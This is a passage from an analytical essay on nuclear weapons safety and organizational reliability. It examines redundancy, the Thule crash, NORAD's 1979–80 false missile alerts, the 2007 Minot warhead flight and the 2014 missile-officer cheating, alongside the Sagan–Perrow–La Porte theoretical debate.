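After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Sagan (2004) applied this argument to people in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. American officials wanted more guards at nuclear sites, partly because leaders had to be seen to act, but Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, quotes his point that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". An extra guard might be working for the terrorists and disable the whole force. Guards might also leave the work to one another, which Sagan called social shirking. And managers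 might overcompensate, taking greater risks because they trust the backup. Leveson and colleagues give the space shuttle Challenger as an example of overcompensation. Its managers approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted a second seal to hold if the first failed, but the cold affected both seals.

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn accepted that guards are not independent of one another but showed how much Sagan's results depended on the numbers Sagan assumed. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Protection peaks at two or three guards and falls to zero at six. If each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by 5 percent of its current level, protection rises to nearly 100 percent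 and stays there for much larger forces.

Bunn also gave reasons why adding guards might make each one more effective. Guards who expect to be outgunned may run away, so a larger force may be more willing to fight. A traitor is also a serious threat among five guards but less of one among twenty. There was no public data on which effects were stronger, so Bunn proposed measuring them in mock attacks designed by people outside the guard force.

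Later work did not settle the matter. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot supply Bunn's missing data. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that an earlier article in the same journal, almost certainly Sagan's, had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished between failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a common outside cause. The distinction is useful at Thule, where a second relay station would have fixed the 1961 problem but would not have stopped a bomber from hitting the radar.

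Leveson and colleagues go further and call redundancy one of the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. They would rather remove the hazard, simplify the design, or separate parts that can damage one another. They argue that redundancy protects well against random breakdowns but poorly against design mistakes. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* likewise attributes past successes to simple systems and gives bomb safety as an example.

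At Thule, simplification would have meant taking the bombs off the monitoring plane and keeping it away from the base. According to Kristensen, the Strategic Air Command ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne alert planes the day after the crash, and by December 1969 it was describing to the Danish military liaison a Thule monitoring flight that carried no nuclear weapons and stayed out of Greenland's airspace. The command could apparently have had its backup without most of the danger.

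### Why the flights ended, and what the inquiry missed

Routine airborne alert ended after the Thule crash in 1968, although the 1966 collision at Palomares had already shown much the same danger. The collision killed seven airmen, and the Navy took 80 days to recover one hydrogen bomb from the Mediterranean. But in 1966 the Joint Chiefs could still offer McNamara a cut in the number of flights instead of an end to them. By 1968 only four bombers flew each day, missiles had made them less important, and a second accident in two years made the compromise hard to defend.

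The location also made the crash more damaging politically. Denmark, which governed Greenland, publicly banned nuclear weapons there and in its airspace, but the National Security Archive has documented that the Danish prime minister had quietly let the Americans bring them in. The crash threatened to expose this, and the American ambassador warned at once that the repercussions in Denmark could be severe. The command's quick response shows that it could change its practice when it had to, but the political damage probably did more to force the change than any new understanding of the risk.

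After Palomares and Thule, investigators concluded that the bombs' explosives were too sensitive to be safe in an aircraft accident and that fire could make the safety circuits unreliable. By 1979 the Los Alamos laboratory had developed a safer explosive. But the official findings left out the danger Sagan later described, which came from the plane's role in the warning system.

Secrecy helped hide that danger. Both governments said the bomber had diverted to Greenland in an emergency and had not been on a routine mission there. The Atomic Energy Commission's report began its account of the flight 90 miles south of Thule, without explaining why the plane was in the area. More than a year after the accident, it also attributed the fire to an electrical fault. An engineer who knew only the public story had no reason to ask what a crash might do to the warning system.

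Some later measures reduced the risk of a false signal. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any nuclear weapons accident that could increase the risk of war. In 1974 Thule got a satellite link, which gave headquarters another way to check on the station without sending a plane.

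## The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

Between November 1979 and June 1980, computers at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, repeatedly sent out false reports of a Soviet missile attack. Because the same command had similar failures within months, these alarms are the clearest test in the nuclear record of whether an organization learns by trial and error. Two senators, and then Congress's auditors, investigated the alarms.

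*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes how the system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor and radars then tracked the missile, so each could confirm or contradict the other. The satellites and the newest radars watching for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon, and a backup post in Maryland. The other sensors reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. Duty officers discussed anything doubtful in a "missile display conference". They could bring in more senior officers through a "threat assessment conference", and the last step, a "missile attack conference", would include the president.

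### A simulated attack on the real screens

On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared as a real one on displays in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data went out for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to decide that no attack was under way. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that it took under six minutes and that officers had noticed anomalies within the first minute, in a report included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars detected nothing.

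Ten fighters took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, but Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* cites a *New York Times* report that missile bases had gone on low-level alert.

NORAD was running a simulation to test its new 427M computers when the data somehow crossed into the live display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure. His letter, published by the National Security Archive, left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Pentagon officials had told reporters that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, and forty years later UPI (2019) still blamed a lieutenant colonel who "accidentally punched a war games tape" into the system.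 The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion.

NORAD had already seen the danger of testing on the live system. When Senator Gary Hart visited after the alarm, officers told him they had asked for a separate test computer but had been turned down for lack of funds. If they were right, much of the responsibility lies with whoever refused the money, however the test data got into the live system.

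Brown called the alarm a "freak incident" and told Carter that a new rule had "eliminated" the possibility of another. The rule required anyone connecting the test computer to the main system to coordinate with and warn everyone concerned. He thought the events gave "considerable reassurance" overall, because redundant sensors and human judgment had caught the mistake.

Test data entered the system as real twice more within four months. Memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describe both cases. On March 5, 1980, a computer at a new radar site processed a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia, following a wrong instruction, set a switch that sent test data out as real. Officers recognized both errors at once and no forces reacted. For the second test, NORAD had briefed all users 72 hours in advance, turned on warning lights and opened a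 voice line. The command had learned to contain this kind of failure but had not eliminated it. Eight days later, Hartinger still assured the Air Force in his letter that "stringent safeguards" would prevent a repetition.

### Twos in place of zeros

The alarms of June 1980 came from another part of the system. The table lists the main events of June 3 in minutes after the first false display, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. It combines Hart and Goldwater's account with Brown's report to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and a NORAD chronology (National Security Archive, *3/6 June False Indications*).

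| Minute | Event on June 3 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2 | The command orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 6 | Its display shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | Pentagon display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | Pentagon duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
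| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 28 | NORAD formally reports no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | The Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

The bomber crews shut down their engines soon after the first display cleared but stayed in their aircraft. The president's airborne command post taxied into position and held there. According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers.

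The Pentagon officer nevertheless called the higher conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Under standing procedures, that call sent the Pacific Command's plane into the air, where it stayed for several hours. Hart and Goldwater put the takeoff after NORAD's final confirmation, while NORAD's chronology puts it slightly earlier.

This alarm is probably also the source of a story about Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. His military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report a Soviet attack, and called off the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the call to November, but Kimball (2019) places it on June 3, which fits the recorded time better.

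Investigators traced the fault to a 46-cent chip in the device that assembled NORAD's messages. NORAD tested its communication lines by continuously sending messages formatted like a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending. The fault had already appeared for six seconds on May 28, when the backup post's display showed 9,000 missiles. NORAD opened a technical investigation, and the fault returned six days later.

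After June 3, NORAD installed software to intercept the error, then ran the same equipment in the same configuration to reproduce it. The error recurred on the afternoon of June 6, and the software failed to stop it. Bomber crews started their engines a second time. Within about four minutes, NORAD reported that there was no attack, but the Strategic Air Command kept its alert going for 17 minutes. NORAD was using the live warning system to look for a fault, as it had in November.

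The chip explains most of the numbers on the screens, such as 200 and 2,020, but it does not obviously explain the 9,000 on May 28 or the six missiles displayed at the Pentagon on June 6. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again. Four laboratories or engineering teams checked whether tarnish on the chip's pins was to blame, and all concluded it was not.

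### Nearly seven conferences a day

Hart and Goldwater also counted the lesser alerts.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences averaged nearly seven a day. Most followed a real physical event, such as a heat source that resembled a rocket motor, and others followed changes to the sensors. Besides the November and June alarms, there were two threat assessment conferences. One followed a Soviet training launch on March 15, 1980, when the possible path of one missile included part of North America. The other followed a radar report of a submarine missile launch, made in Oregon on October 3, 1979. Hart and Goldwater attribute that report to a rocket body falling out of orbit, but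 two days after the incident, Odom (1979) had written in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation made such an explanation less probable.

These figures leave out the kind of failure that caused the June alarms. NORAD officers guessed that a computer or communications device sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these failures before June 1980. As with the corrected errors on aircraft carriers, the organization had no count to show whether a serious fault was becoming more common.

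### The senators and the auditors

On June 20, 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Hart, a Democrat, and Barry Goldwater, a Republican, to investigate. In their October report, they accepted the chip as the immediate cause but were more disturbed by how the Air Force managed the system. It had split responsibility among four major commands, partly because cuts to the air defense forces had carried over to missile warning, which was becoming more important. They found no evidence that this had caused the June alarms. They also criticized the rules for buying computers, which were the same for missile warning as for payroll. NORAD's system was conceived in 1968 and came into use in 1979.

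Representative Jack Brooks then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, whether the buying rules were to blame. Brooks had a stake in the answer because the law behind those rules was known as the Brooks Act. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found no link between the rules and either the alarms or the delays to the 427M system. The auditors attributed the alarms to faulty operating procedures and too few software checks on outgoing messages, and called such failures preventable.

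GAO blamed the delays on divided management and on a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs to make NORAD use standard military computers. These computers were not designed to process live data, and NORAD had protested against using them to track objects in space. By 1978 NORAD had put off 49 missile warning requirements because the computers lacked capacity. NORAD's commander had asked three times, without success, for the program's managers to move from Massachusetts to Colorado, and in 1977 the contracting office rejected a review group's advice to put one manager in charge.

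GAO's case on the delays is stronger than the senators', because its auditors had reported the same problems in 1978, before any of the alarms, and the Air Force's inspector general later agreed with them. But the delays do not explain the alarms. A bad chip is a component failure in Perrow's terms, but its failure could look like a Soviet attack only because the same message was used both to test a line and to warn of an attack. Perrow lists this kind of double function among the signs of a complex system.

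### Who prompted the repairs

The military made the first repairs itself, soon after June 3. The command posts opened continuous voice lines, and NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. On June 12, eight days before the Senate asked for an inquiry, the Joint Chiefs issued new warning procedures. These and further instructions on June 27 barred commanders from moving forces on computer-generated warnings unless the sensors directly confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive. NORAD later changed the format of its test messages, added automatic error checks, and installed a display of what it was sending out. None of these measures required new science, and NORAD could have taken them before the chip failed.

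The separate test facility took longer. NORAD had asked for it before the November alarm but got it only afterward, at a cost of $16 million. The approvals normally took 12 to 18 months, but senior officials completed them in under two once they wanted the facility. It began limited operation in September 1980. The press had reported the November alarm almost at once, and Hart had visited within weeks, so no one can say what the Pentagon would have done without outside attention.

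Senior officials did not welcome that attention. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom warned that a protest from the Soviet leader could build public support for "a major investigation". In June, Brown promised Carter that the Pentagon would be "brutally honest internally" while fixing the problem "with a minimum of publicity". He kept the first part of that promise, telling Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers and that the situation was "very serious". But six days later, in *False Missile Alerts* (1980), Brown suggested telling the public that human safeguards would catch every false alert. The outside inquiries did not find the chip, but they made public the number of alerts, the fact that records of computer errors were missing, and the years of warnings about management.

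The false report of October 28, 1962, which also involved test data, seems to have been mostly forgotten. Brown's November report, Hart and Goldwater, and GAO do not mention it. NORAD's request for a separate test computer shows that its staff understood the hazard, but not that they remembered 1962. One important improvement since then was that the sensors for checking a warning were now working, which gave officers good reason to disbelieve the screens.

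### Did the human check make the system safe?

Sagan treats these events as normal accidents and as evidence of poor learning. In his view, defense officials blamed a cheap chip or a man with a tape to avoid admitting that they had designed parts of the command system badly. He also argues that the result might have been worse if the false data had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

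Hart and Goldwater write that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war, because people correctly judged the false data each time and starting a bomber's engines is a reversible precaution. An opinion article in Warrior Maven uses their report to argue that claims of a near-miss are greatly exaggerated, and notes that no missile attack conference has ever taken place.

The senators are right that these alarms were far from causing a launch. But the officers' judgment depended on the sensors showing no threat, and the senators' figures allow a rough estimate of the chance that the sensors would have shown a possible threat during a false alarm. There were 147 conferences on possible threats in 18 months, or about one every four days. If each lasted ten minutes, a 33-minute false alarm had about a 1 in 125 chance of overlapping with one. Even then, officers would probably have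 noticed that the sensors and the computer disagreed about the number of missiles. The risk would have been higher in a crisis, with more Soviet launches to watch and less willingness to wait. Brown also saw an opposite danger, that people who had been through repeated false alarms might ignore a real one.

Bruce Blair, the former missile officer, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to alerts. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of testimony from September 1985, reports that NORAD had dealt with the causes of the earlier alarms but that false events had not stopped. The central command post still had no uninterruptible power supply, which GAO had been saying for years that it needed. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) reports that the Air Force had spent almost eight years on five programs to modernize the system,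 and that no phase of any of them was in operation.

The quiet was therefore probably due more to the new rule against moving forces on unconfirmed computer data than to reliable computers. High-reliability theorists can fairly cite that rule as an example of learning from error. The need for it was already clear from the November alarm, when ten fighters and the president's command plane took off in response to a warning that sensor data never supported.

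## The Minot weapons flight of 2007 and the missile-crew cheating of 2014

Sagan published *The Limits of Safety* in 1993, a year after the Air Force dissolved the Strategic Air Command and divided its bombers, missiles and tankers among other commands. Two later failures therefore test his argument on evidence he could not have selected to support it. In August 2007 a B-52 carried six nuclear warheads across the United States without anyone knowing. In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that missile launch officers in Montana had been cheating on their tests. The reforms that followed the flight probably contributed to the cheating.

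### Six warheads on the wrong pylon

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Crews at Minot removed the warheads, and bombers carried the missiles south in sets of six, each on a pylon under a wing. Two pylons were due to fly on August 30. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by a panel of outside advisers under the retired general Larry Welch, the munitions staff replaced one pylon with another whose parts were closer to expiring. They changed the movement plan but not the work documents that crews used every day, so the crews collected the original pylon, which still had its warheads.

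Minot stored missiles with and without warheads in the same building, and the two kinds looked the same from outside. Crews had once marked the unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and a ring of orange cones. By 2007 they used a single sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon.

Four groups should still have caught the mistake before takeoff.

| Who should have checked | What they did |
|---|---|
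| Crew opening the storage building | Did not properly verify what was on each missile |
| Convoy crew | Hooked up the trailer while the first check was still going on, and did not make its own |
| Aircraft's crew chief | Accepted the missiles without verifying them |
| Bomber's crew | Looked at only one pylon, the harmless one |

The detail about the bomber's crew comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. Maintenance and scheduling staff also had chances to catch the mistake. According to *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008), the record of a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on the flight, a deputy maintenance chief noticed that the pylon's number was wrong and did not tell his supervisor. The scheduling office also let the pylon leave without verifying its status.

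The warheads were missing for more than 36 hours before anyone noticed. The bomber stood on the ramp at Barksdale for nine of those hours before a convoy crew came to unload it. That crew presumably expected harmless missiles too, but it followed the checklist and found the warheads.

Four independent checks should almost never miss the same mistake, but at Minot they all did, probably because everyone believed the missiles were harmless. The procedure was the same whatever a crew believed, yet when Welch's panel interviewed other crews, some did not think that "verify" meant physically looking. The Air Force had also stopped requiring a signature and a record of serial numbers each time one crew handed bomber weapons to the next, though it kept this rule for missile warheads. Crews had taken small shortcuts for years without adequate review by anyone above the base's own commanders, so the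 failure was more than a one-day lapse by four groups.

The 2007 flight fits Sagan's account of organizations better than Perrow's account of systems. It was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense. Moving missiles to an aircraft is loosely coupled work, because a crew can stop at any point, and the error was easy to understand once somebody looked.

The Minot incident was also less dangerous than the crashes at Palomares and Thule. The Air Force told the senators that the weapons were never armed and that plutonium could hardly spread unless the warheads' conventional explosive went off, which was designed to decompose in a fire without detonating. Engineers had applied lessons from the earlier accidents to this design. Theft was a more realistic worry, since the loaded bomber at Minot lacked the extra guards that nuclear weapons require.

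### "A small group of airmen"

The Air Force temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. Its investigator told the senators that about 25 had failed to do something required of them. Thirteen faced action under military law, and seven leaders lost their posts, including the commander of a bomber wing.

Lieutenant General Daniel Darnell, speaking for the Air Force, attributed the incident to a breakdown of leadership and discipline "among a small group of airmen". Senator John Warner pointed out that this was hard to reconcile with the Air Force's own evidence of a long decline. Darnell did mention that decline in his written testimony, so he did not blame only the operators, but he emphasized the two bases.

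Welch's panel put more weight on what had happened higher up in the Air Force. In 1990 a two-star general at Air Force headquarters worked on nuclear forces every day. By 2007 the most senior officer doing so was a colonel. B-52 crews and weapons handlers typically estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission, and handling the weapons had come to seem like an exercise.

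Expert panels had warned the Defense Department about this in 1995, 1998 and 2006. Senior leaders apparently received the reports well, but few of the recommendations had any lasting effect. Welch told the senators that his own task force had identified problems since 1992 and that the corrections "didn't endure". This is better evidence for Sagan than the skipped checks. Leaders had the warnings in writing, so secrecy and fear had not kept the bad news from them, but they gave their attention to other things, such as the wars the Air Force was fighting.

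In March 2008 the Pentagon also learned that the Air Force had sent Taiwan four nose-section assemblies for nuclear missiles in 2006 instead of helicopter batteries, and had not recovered them for more than a year. The Air Force's civilian secretary and its chief of staff both resigned. Blaming operators usually protects people at that level, so their resignations count against a simple version of Sagan's prediction.

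Defense Secretary Robert Gates then asked James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, to lead a wider inquiry, the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management. Its report, *The Air Force's Nuclear Mission* (2008), concluded that the Air Force lacked a culture of critical self-assessment. For example, Air Force leaders did not mention, even in private meetings, a recent incident in which someone had mishandled code components for missiles, and the task force learned of it from the press.

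In his second report, Schlesinger looked beyond the Air Force and described a "distressing degree of inattention" to nuclear weapons among senior officials across the Defense Department, according to Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009), although the panel thought the Navy had kept up its standards. The Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial *Schlesinger’s Second Bite* notes that Gates disciplined nobody this time, when the failings were his own senior staff's.

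The Federation of American Scientists' *The Minot Investigations* argues that Schlesinger's task force moved from fixing the handling of nuclear weapons to promoting them. The criticism has some merit, since the task force's first report also recommends courses and war games to change attitudes toward nuclear weapons. But the report's findings on inspections don't depend on anyone's view of deterrence.

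### Inspections that everyone passed

Minot had usually done well in inspections. Schlesinger's task force published the results of the Air Force's nuclear surety inspections, which test whether a unit handles its weapons safely and securely. Units passed all 18 inspections in fiscal years 2006 and 2007, compared with 82 percent over the previous eighteen years. At the earlier rate, 18 straight passes would happen by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The units might have improved, but the Minot flight took place during this run, so it is more likely that the inspections were missing problems.

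One reason was that units knew when the inspectors were coming. An Air Force review found that officials scheduled visits up to 18 months ahead, which let commanders pick their best people. Even a "no-notice" inspection came with 72 hours' warning, whereas the Strategic Air Command had given less than an hour. Schlesinger's task force recommended surprise inspections and more frequent tests of readiness.

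The Air Force put its bombers and land-based missiles under a new Global Strike Command, appointed more senior officers to nuclear posts, and inspected its units much more. Within a few years there were signs that the Air Force had gone too far. Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board* that a follow-up by Welch's task force, three and a half years after the flight, found progress and some serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections of bomber and missile units.

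Inspections were still a heavy burden in 2013. The missile wing at Minot had 32 inspections or similar events that year, which took up more than 100 days. A single nuclear surety inspection could bring 90 inspectors to an American base.

### The tests at Malmstrom

Crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had improvised the first Minuteman launch arrangements in 1962. The base still had Minuteman missiles in 2014, and its launch officers took regular written tests on procedures. In January 2014 Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James announced that investigators had implicated 92 of these officers, about half the total, in cheating on the tests. Some had cheated, and others had known about it and kept quiet. PBS pointed out that reviewers had rated the nuclear force "thoroughly professional" only the year before.

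The pass mark was 90 percent, but James said the officers had cheated to get perfect scores rather than just to pass. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces, one internal and one led by Welch and the retired admiral John Harvey. The outside review, published by the Department of Defense (2014), found that the tests had turned from a check on what officers knew into "career-defining events". Officers sought high scores because high scorers could become instructors, who spent two shifts a month in an underground control center instead of eight.

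Counting only perfect scores is harsh even on good officers. Suppose a test has 30 questions and an officer has a 97 percent chance of answering each one correctly. He will get a perfect score about 40 percent of the time, and three in a row about 6 percent of the time. If he is honest, he will usually lose out to a colleague who cheats. The cheating also hurts the commander, who can't tell from a set of perfect scores which procedures the crews have misunderstood.

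Welch and Harvey looked for causes beyond the people who had cheated, without excusing the cheating. They praised the Air Force's investigation at Malmstrom for also examining leadership and culture. They compared it with a Navy inquiry into cheating in Charleston, South Carolina, by sailors who trained others to run nuclear reactors. The pressures there were similar, but the investigators had examined only the facts about the accused, and Welch and Harvey wanted the Navy to report on the wider causes. The Navy had come out of Schlesinger's inquiry much better than the Air Force, but its good record on weapons did not prevent it from investigating the cheating too narrowly.

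### How the demand for perfection discouraged honest reporting

Welch and Harvey traced the trouble to leaders who demanded zero mistakes in everything, including paperwork, mainly to avoid outside criticism. One person's error could make a whole missile wing or submarine fail an inspection. Commanders responded with more rules and monitoring, and the reviewers blamed them for a "climate of fear". A senior sergeant told the reviewers that his people spent more time proving they were doing the job right than doing it.

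This fear distorted what headquarters knew. In one unit, which the reviewers thought was not unusual, almost every post was filled on paper, but the unit had only 40 percent of its authorized number of experienced technicians and filled the gap with apprentices. To alert headquarters, its commander would have had to lower the unit's official readiness rating, which commanders seldom wanted to do. Their superiors saw full staffing and missiles on alert, and concluded that all was well.

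A program meant to ensure that everyone near nuclear weapons was fit for duty had also grown so strict that a sprained ankle or an eye exam could lead to a suspension, so some of the most conscientious people went without medical care they needed to avoid letting down their teams. The Defense Department had already dropped most of the extra requirements behind such practices, but the reviewers found no commander who had ended the practices, and most commanders admitted keeping them as a defense against inspectors.

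Sagan had argued that fear of punishment leads people to hide mistakes, and the reviewers found something close to this twenty years later. The reforms after 2007 made the problem worse in at least one respect, because the reviewers say the Air Force's inspection culture had accelerated since then. Closer inspection was a reasonable first response to Minot, because crews had skipped checks and inspectors had missed it. But harder inspections with heavy penalties gave people more reason to hide mistakes, and could make a unit look better on paper while its commander learned less about it.

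Welch and Harvey recommended that commanders correct errors instead of punishing people for them, and leave each decision to the lowest-ranking person qualified to make it. They also wanted inspectors to report on how well headquarters supported a unit. Much of this resembles how high-reliability theorists had described aircraft carriers. In a case that Weick and Sutcliffe retell, a seaman on the Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck. Officers sent aircraft elsewhere until the crew found it, and the next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony. High-reliability theorists would see such a small lapse as useful information, whereas the nuclear forces had come to treat small lapses as offenses.

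### Whether the reforms lasted

The frankness of the reviews is the strongest evidence for the high-reliability view. Retired commanders of the nuclear forces criticized their successors publicly and in detail, which would have been hard to imagine in 1962. Hagel accepted the findings and ordered corrective action in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Enterprise Review Corrective Action Implementation* (2014), but noted that both reviews considered the deterrent safe, secure and effective.

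But the frankness came mostly from outsiders and retired officers, and only after a public embarrassment. The cheating was one of several such embarrassments, according to *Independent Review of DOD's Nuclear Enterprise* (MacDonald, 2014). In another, a general had lost his command after drunken behavior on a trip to Russia. The Pentagon had the outside review by June but did not release it until November. People in the forces told Welch and Harvey that they were used to a severe reaction whenever an incident made the news, followed within months by business as usual.

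Hagel's reforms have received attention for longer than the advice of the 1995, 1998 and 2006 panels, which mostly lapsed. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) counts 175 recommendations from the two 2014 reviews and reports that the Defense Department was still making progress on them seven years later, though it could better monitor its long-standing problems. This sustained attention is a clear improvement, but it is weaker evidence that launch officers have become less afraid to admit mistakes, because the department can complete a recommendation without making it any safer for them to do so.

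## The high-reliability theorists' reply, and what eighty years without an accidental detonation show

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange about Sagan's book. La Porte objected to the book in "A Strawman Speaks Up". Perrow welcomed it in a comment as "the enhancement of a theory of accidents", and La Porte and Rochlin answered him in a rejoinder. Sagan contributed "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability". Scholars have argued along much the same lines since.

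### La Porte's objection

Sagan had labelled high-reliability theory optimistic and Perrow's theory pessimistic. According to Bourrier, the labels were Sagan's own, and he was the first to treat the two theories as rivals. La Porte saw his group's work as a follow-up to Perrow's and denied that the two competed.

If La Porte is right, Sagan was partly testing a claim that the high-reliability researchers never made. Reporting that carrier crews cross-check one another is not the same as promising that a bomber command with similar habits will never lose a weapon. The group also hadn't set out to advise anyone.

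The group also meant the label "high-reliability organization" to cover very few cases. An organization qualified only if society demanded that it operate without failure, and the researchers never counted NASA as one. They also rejected the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's view that trial and error is the best way to manage risk.

Even an organization that qualifies may not stay reliable. The Danish safety scientist Jens Rasmussen addressed the dispute at a NATO workshop on nuclear arms safety in August 1994. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, summarizes his paper. Rasmussen thought the two theories were more compatible than Sagan had allowed, since Perrow never told organizations to do without redundancy and the Berkeley group never said the organizations it studied could not fail. But he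 noted that competition can sharply reduce what people will pay for protection against very rare events, and that recent large accidents had happened after organizations let their systems drift outside the limits the designers had assumed. La Porte also took the problem of lasting reliability seriously. Bourrier reports that from 1998 to 2003 he did research at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory on the institutional difficulties of nuclear work that must continue for generations.

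La Porte's defense is fair to the fieldwork but leaves out how much the group had argued with Perrow before Sagan joined the debate. Its early papers discussed Perrow's claims and aimed to build a different framework. In 1988 Roberts wrote, rather provocatively, that Perrow looked at organizations like an engineer. The title of La Porte and Consolini's 1991 paper, *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, implies that a theory had made a wrong prediction.

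If the Berkeley studies describe only a few unusual organizations in unusual conditions, as this defense holds, nobody can cite them as a reason to think that good management will keep a nuclear arsenal safe. That practical claim made the theory important outside universities, and it was the claim Sagan had tested.

### Perrow's answer, and Sagan's turn to politics

Perrow turned down the offer of a shared project and denied that high-reliability theory had grown out of his own. Bourrier points out that Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley group mostly watched people at work.

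Each method has its own bias. Serious failures are rare even in a badly run organization, so a researcher who spends a week at sea will see almost nothing but successes. Perrow complained that the Berkeley researchers had gone native, but a historian on his side of the debate who reads only incident reports may underestimate how well the system worked on the days when no alarms went off.

Sagan's article called for constant awareness that "politics pervades organizations that manage hazardous technologies". *Limites da Segurança*, a set of slides on his conclusions, lists four reasons he had become more pessimistic than Perrow. The familiar ones are fear under strict discipline and incentives to hide mistakes. He added that middle managers make many decisions according to their own priorities, so a sincere commitment to safety at the top may not reach the people who act. He also added that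 safety is hard to measure, and asked whether a count of accidents shows how reliable an aircraft carrier is when the Navy keeps the records.

None of these reasons depends on interactive complexity or tight coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins takes up this point in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that recent attempts to expand Perrow's theory by adding power and group interest end up replacing it.

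He seems to be right. The long delay in fitting safer designs to old bombs shows that money, pride and rank can block a known repair. The same thing could happen in a simple, slow-moving system, and something like it happened at Minot. Perrow's two properties better explain other cases, such as the patrol plane at Thule that could have destroyed the radar it was there to check. One can therefore accept most of what Sagan says about military politics and still doubt that serious accidents are inevitable. Sagan's political theory is also less fatalistic than Perrow's in one respect, although pessimism led him to it. Interests are easier to change than the physics of a weapon, since a legislature can alter budgets, careers and reporting rules.

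The claim that organizations put off expensive lessons until outsiders press them can be tested. If it is true, historians should seldom find an organization making a costly repair unprompted. The evidence from the arsenal is mixed. Outsiders forced the decision on the W69 missile, but the military changed its warning procedures in June 1980 before the Senate had asked for an inquiry. Those changes were cheap, though, and the press was already watching.

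### Can any record refute either theory?

Perrow's theory predicts that a serious accident will eventually happen, but it gives no date or rate. In *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable. They would still teach it to people who design and run technology because, in their view, even if it is a truism, society does not act as though it were true and so keeps setting itself up for disasters. That is a reasonable defense of the theory as a warning, but it doesn't help determine whether the warning applies to one arsenal more than another.

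Another objection, from Hopkins, is that normal accident theory applies to only a tiny category of accidents and defines its concepts too poorly for readers to tell which accidents belong in it. In 2001 he argued that even Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. Bourrier remarks that this leaves readers "quite lost", since Perrow had already excluded Bhopal and Chernobyl.

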